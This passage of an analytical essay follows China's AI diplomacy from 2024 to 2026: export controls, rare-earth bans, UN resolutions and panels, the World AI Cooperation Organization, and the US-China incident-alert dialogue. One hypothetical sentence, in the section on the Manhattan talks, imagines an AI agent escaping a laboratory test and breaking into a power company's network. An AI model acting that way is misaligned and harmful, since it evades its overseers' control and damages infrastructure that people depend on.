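His remarks about supply chains were better supported. American rules now govern which data centres in Malaysia or Brazil can serve a Chinese customer. In October 2026 the United States also told its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the move. DeepSeek has released models that support Huawei's chips, which makes it easier for other Chinese companies to stop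 using Nvidia's, and engineers increasingly have to write software for both.

Wang left out China's part in the split. In July 2026 the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Washington had licensed many more. When Beijing let the first deliveries through in August, it required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James. Wang's 2025 prediction of "self-isolation" has also not come true for the United States. Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business but has plenty of other customers.

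### China's own fences

China also restricts exports, and some of its restrictions closely resemble the ones Wang criticised. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and other electronics. Beijing later suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. US officials also complained in September that China was delivering less than it had promised of its rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on rare earths.

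In October 2025 China went further and told foreign companies they would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. It suspended the rule about a month later. Xinhua reported that Guo also called the American chip rule of 2026 "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its own law to companies abroad, as China's rule would have done.

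Beijing says it is only retaliating. Wang told Reuters in 2025 that China would "definitely take countermeasures in response to arbitrary pressure", and the Ministry of Commerce repeated the threat over the November chip rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Retaliation is a reasonable defence of the gallium ban, which targeted the United States and followed an American measure. But the ban is also the kind of fragmentation Wang had warned about, regardless of who started it.

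Retaliation doesn't explain every restriction. By the end of 2023 China had banned the export of technology for refining rare earths and for making some of the magnets that use them. The ban covers every country, including the developing countries with which Wang offered to share the fruits of Chinese innovation.

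## What became of the proposals he announced?

Wang's proposals that needed only votes or signatures made the most progress. The UN General Assembly passed China's resolution on AI within four months of his 2024 press conference, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI organisation in July 2026. The help for developing countries is harder to measure. Cooperation between major countries, which was the subject of Phoenix TV's question, did not produce a regular dialogue with the United States until September 2026, and there are still few details about that dialogue.

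### The resolution

The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building on 1 July 2024 without a vote, with more than 140 countries as sponsors. It encourages governments to help developing countries with skills, infrastructure and access to technology, and it covers only civilian AI. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is a recommendation, so it doesn't legally require rich countries to give anything.

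The Assembly had already adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, also without a vote, on 21 March 2024, two weeks after Wang's press conference. China backed that resolution, and the United States supported China's in July.

The two resolutions overlap a good deal, since both favour closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The American one puts more weight on safeguards and calls for countries to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law. China's emphasises equal access and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that Chinese diplomats could quote against export controls. Washington still tightened its chip controls five months later.

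Wang delivered what he had promised, but the promise was modest. In practice, the resolution served mainly as a basis for later Chinese programmes, which could now claim the General Assembly's support.

### Training and open science

The first of those programmes was the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which Wang launched in New York in September 2024 and cited in his answer about DeepSeek the following March. Much of the plan lists aims, such as better digital infrastructure and more diverse training data. Its most concrete promise was to hold ten training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. China also set up a group of supportive countries at the UN and leads it with Zambia.

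Chinese officials have since described this help in general terms. When reporters asked about AI governance in June 2026, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's main economic planning agency, spoke of regular exchanges and training to fill gaps in technology, talent and governance, according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). Three weeks later Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, said much the same in Shanghai, according to the ministry's summary, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press Conference* (2026). Neither account gives the number of people trained, the budget or the amount of computing power provided, and without those figures nobody can judge whether the plan has narrowed the AI divide.

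Ten seminars would not have narrowed the gap much in any case. An official who spends two weeks in Shanghai may go home able to write better rules for buying AI systems, but the country will have no more chips or engineers than before. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report generally favourable to Beijing, comes close to the same conclusion. It argues that cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, access to platforms and short training courses, and build up local computing, data, talent and the tools to test models for safety.

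That would cost far more than seminars. Brazil alone plans to invest about $4 billion in AI over four years, according to Yao. In February 2026, Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund to help all developing countries build basic AI capacity.

The open-science initiative is even harder to assess. Xi announced it with Brazil, South Africa and the African Union at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, to give developing countries better access to new research. It covers science in general, so any effect on AI would be hard to isolate, and Wang gave no figures for it in 2025.

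China's biggest contribution to other countries' AI has probably come from its companies, through freely downloadable models like DeepSeek's. In Malaysia, Yao reports, the company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and a national laboratory has adapted models from another Chinese company, Z.ai, for local use. Yao calls this "sovereign", which overstates Malaysia's independence because the system is built on another country's chips. Malaysia can, however, keep and modify the models it downloads, which it could not do with models rented from a foreign company.

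This fits Wang's offer to share the fruits of Chinese innovation better than the action plan does. But Malaysia already has data centres and engineers, which many developing countries lack.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

Wang's third proposal was an international institution for governing AI under the UN framework. Two UN bodies and one separate organisation now cover parts of that role.

| Body | Legal basis | Relation to the UN | Role |
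|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Part of it | 40 experts assess the evidence |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | Part of it | Governments and others discuss policy |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement between states, July 2026 | Separate | Cooperation and help for developing countries |

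The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue together. The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's abilities and risks, without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a yearly meeting, which first took place in Geneva in July 2026 and covered the panel's preliminary findings, according to Yao.

China supported both, but they can't be credited to Wang. Many governments wanted something similar, and both came out of the UN's advisory body and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted in September 2024.

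The United States let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote. A month later, however, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

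The United States objected strongly to the panel, but the panel can't license a model, inspect a laboratory or fine anyone, so it is a long way from central control. The American worry makes more sense as a fear of what might come next, because other governments could cite the dangers the panel identifies when they ask for rules.

The vote also shows the limits of Wang's approach. China and its partners can win almost any General Assembly vote on AI, but the United States, which has the leading AI companies, can ignore the result.

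### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China outlined the organization's purposes at the time as cooperation on innovation, narrowing the AI divide, and coordination of rules and technical standards between countries. Wang said in June 2026 that China was speeding up preparations, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported the signing in one sentence, without listing the signatories or describing the organization's powers.

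Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to at least 37, which is fast for a new international organisation. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Signing is usually only the first step, though, and in many countries parliament must approve such an agreement before the country becomes a member.

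None of the eight is a leading developer of AI. This suits an organisation that Yao describes as a cooperation platform for the Global South, and it gives a voice to countries that the main AI initiatives had left out. But the absence of leading developers is a serious weakness for safety, because an agreement signed by Togo and Vietnam gives nobody the authority to examine a dangerous model trained by a company in California or London. The United States, which objects even to a panel of scientists, is very unlikely to join.

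In 2024 Wang proposed an institution under the UN framework, but this organisation rests on its own agreement between states and needs no UN body's approval. Zhou said in June that China still supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, so Beijing evidently sees the organisation as compatible with that role. The organisation could also move closer to the UN later, as the International Organization for Migration did when it joined the UN system in 2016, having begun outside it in 1951.

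The second difference from Wang's proposal is the new organisation's purpose. Wang spoke of governing AI, but the organisation has "cooperation" in its name and in most descriptions of its work. Coordinating standards would be a form of governance if members adopted the standards and companies had to follow them, but China has presented the organisation as a place for countries to work together, not as a regulator.

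A charitable explanation is that Beijing founded a smaller body with willing partners because it could not create a UN regulator against American opposition. A less charitable one is that an organisation based in Shanghai, with China as by far its strongest member, serves Chinese interests better than a UN agency would. Both are probably true. Published voting rules and budget contributions would be better evidence than any speech of which explanation matters more.

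### From Geneva to New York

On 14 May 2024, soon after Wang first answered a question about AI, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the first talks between their governments devoted to the technology. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to be planning otherwise, so the agreement required little change from them, and it included no means of verification. Still, it was the first time the two presidents had applied the principle of human control to a specific decision, which Wang had not done in March.

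A Foreign Ministry official had led the Chinese side in Geneva, but Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, led it at the talks of September 2026. He met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, at a bank's headquarters in Manhattan on 20 September. China's Ministry of Commerce called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Wang's ministry handles the new organisation in Shanghai, but trade officials now largely run China's most important AI talks.

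In Manhattan the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and broke into the network of an American power company, Washington might take it for an attack by the Chinese state and respond in kind. A warning from Beijing could prevent that mistake.

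Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc notes that the controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, because neither side could hold back on safety to get a better deal on chips.

Beijing did not accept the American idea immediately, but did so within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The two countries agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence"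 in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence".

The agreement left the details for later. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, quotes someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short and that the two sides would take up specifics in November. According to the commentary, they have no shared definition of a major risk or a serious loss of control, and they still need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, how much to disclose, and what happens if one side keeps quiet.

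Reporting incidents is the hardest of these, because a government that does so admits that one of its companies lost control of a model and may reveal how capable the model is. Each side will be tempted to report late or not at all, and the other may never find out.

### Wang's October appeal

Wang returned to the subject on 23 October, when he met John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board, and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. He said that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI well together and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He wanted them to go beyond guarding against risks and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards".

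Wang had also mentioned human control in his 2024 answer, but the emphasis on the United States and China was new. Having the two countries work out rules first, for the rest of the world to then apply, would be hard to reconcile with his 2024 complaint about countries left "on the menu". He may have meant only that the two should start a discussion for others to join, and his two American listeners were probably most interested in what their own country might do. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to be heard.

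There is a good practical case for starting with an agreement between the American and Chinese governments. The companies with the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese, so it would cover most of the immediate danger. But it would sacrifice the equality that Wang had promised every other country.

### Did the November round take place?

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. His point about human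 judgment closely matches what Wang had been asking for since 2024.

In September, Bessent told CNBC that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks (ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). He later said only that the leaders' meeting there the following week would advance the dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 17 November the talks were still due, and it was not clear from public statements who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

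Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a separate round of AI talks. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Bessent listed the trip's achievements on CNBC on 20 November and did not mention one either. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the round as set for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for Caixin.

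It is unclear whether the round took place. Officials may have held it quietly in Shenzhen, or the two governments may have missed the planned date. If they did meet, they have given the meeting much less publicity than they gave the dialogue when they announced it.

Bessent reported one result from Shenzhen. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets can be involved without being in control. Bessent also referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", which are very different promises. In the Chinese account, Xi spoke of human control in general. That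 account does not mention a military agreement, so for now the evidence for one is mainly American.

Abiri argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices would go some way toward that, but comparing methods doesn't oblige a company to use them. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global AI regulation in front of the other leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition makes the globally applicable rules Wang had proposed four weeks earlier unlikely.

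The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will limit the time they have to discuss AI.
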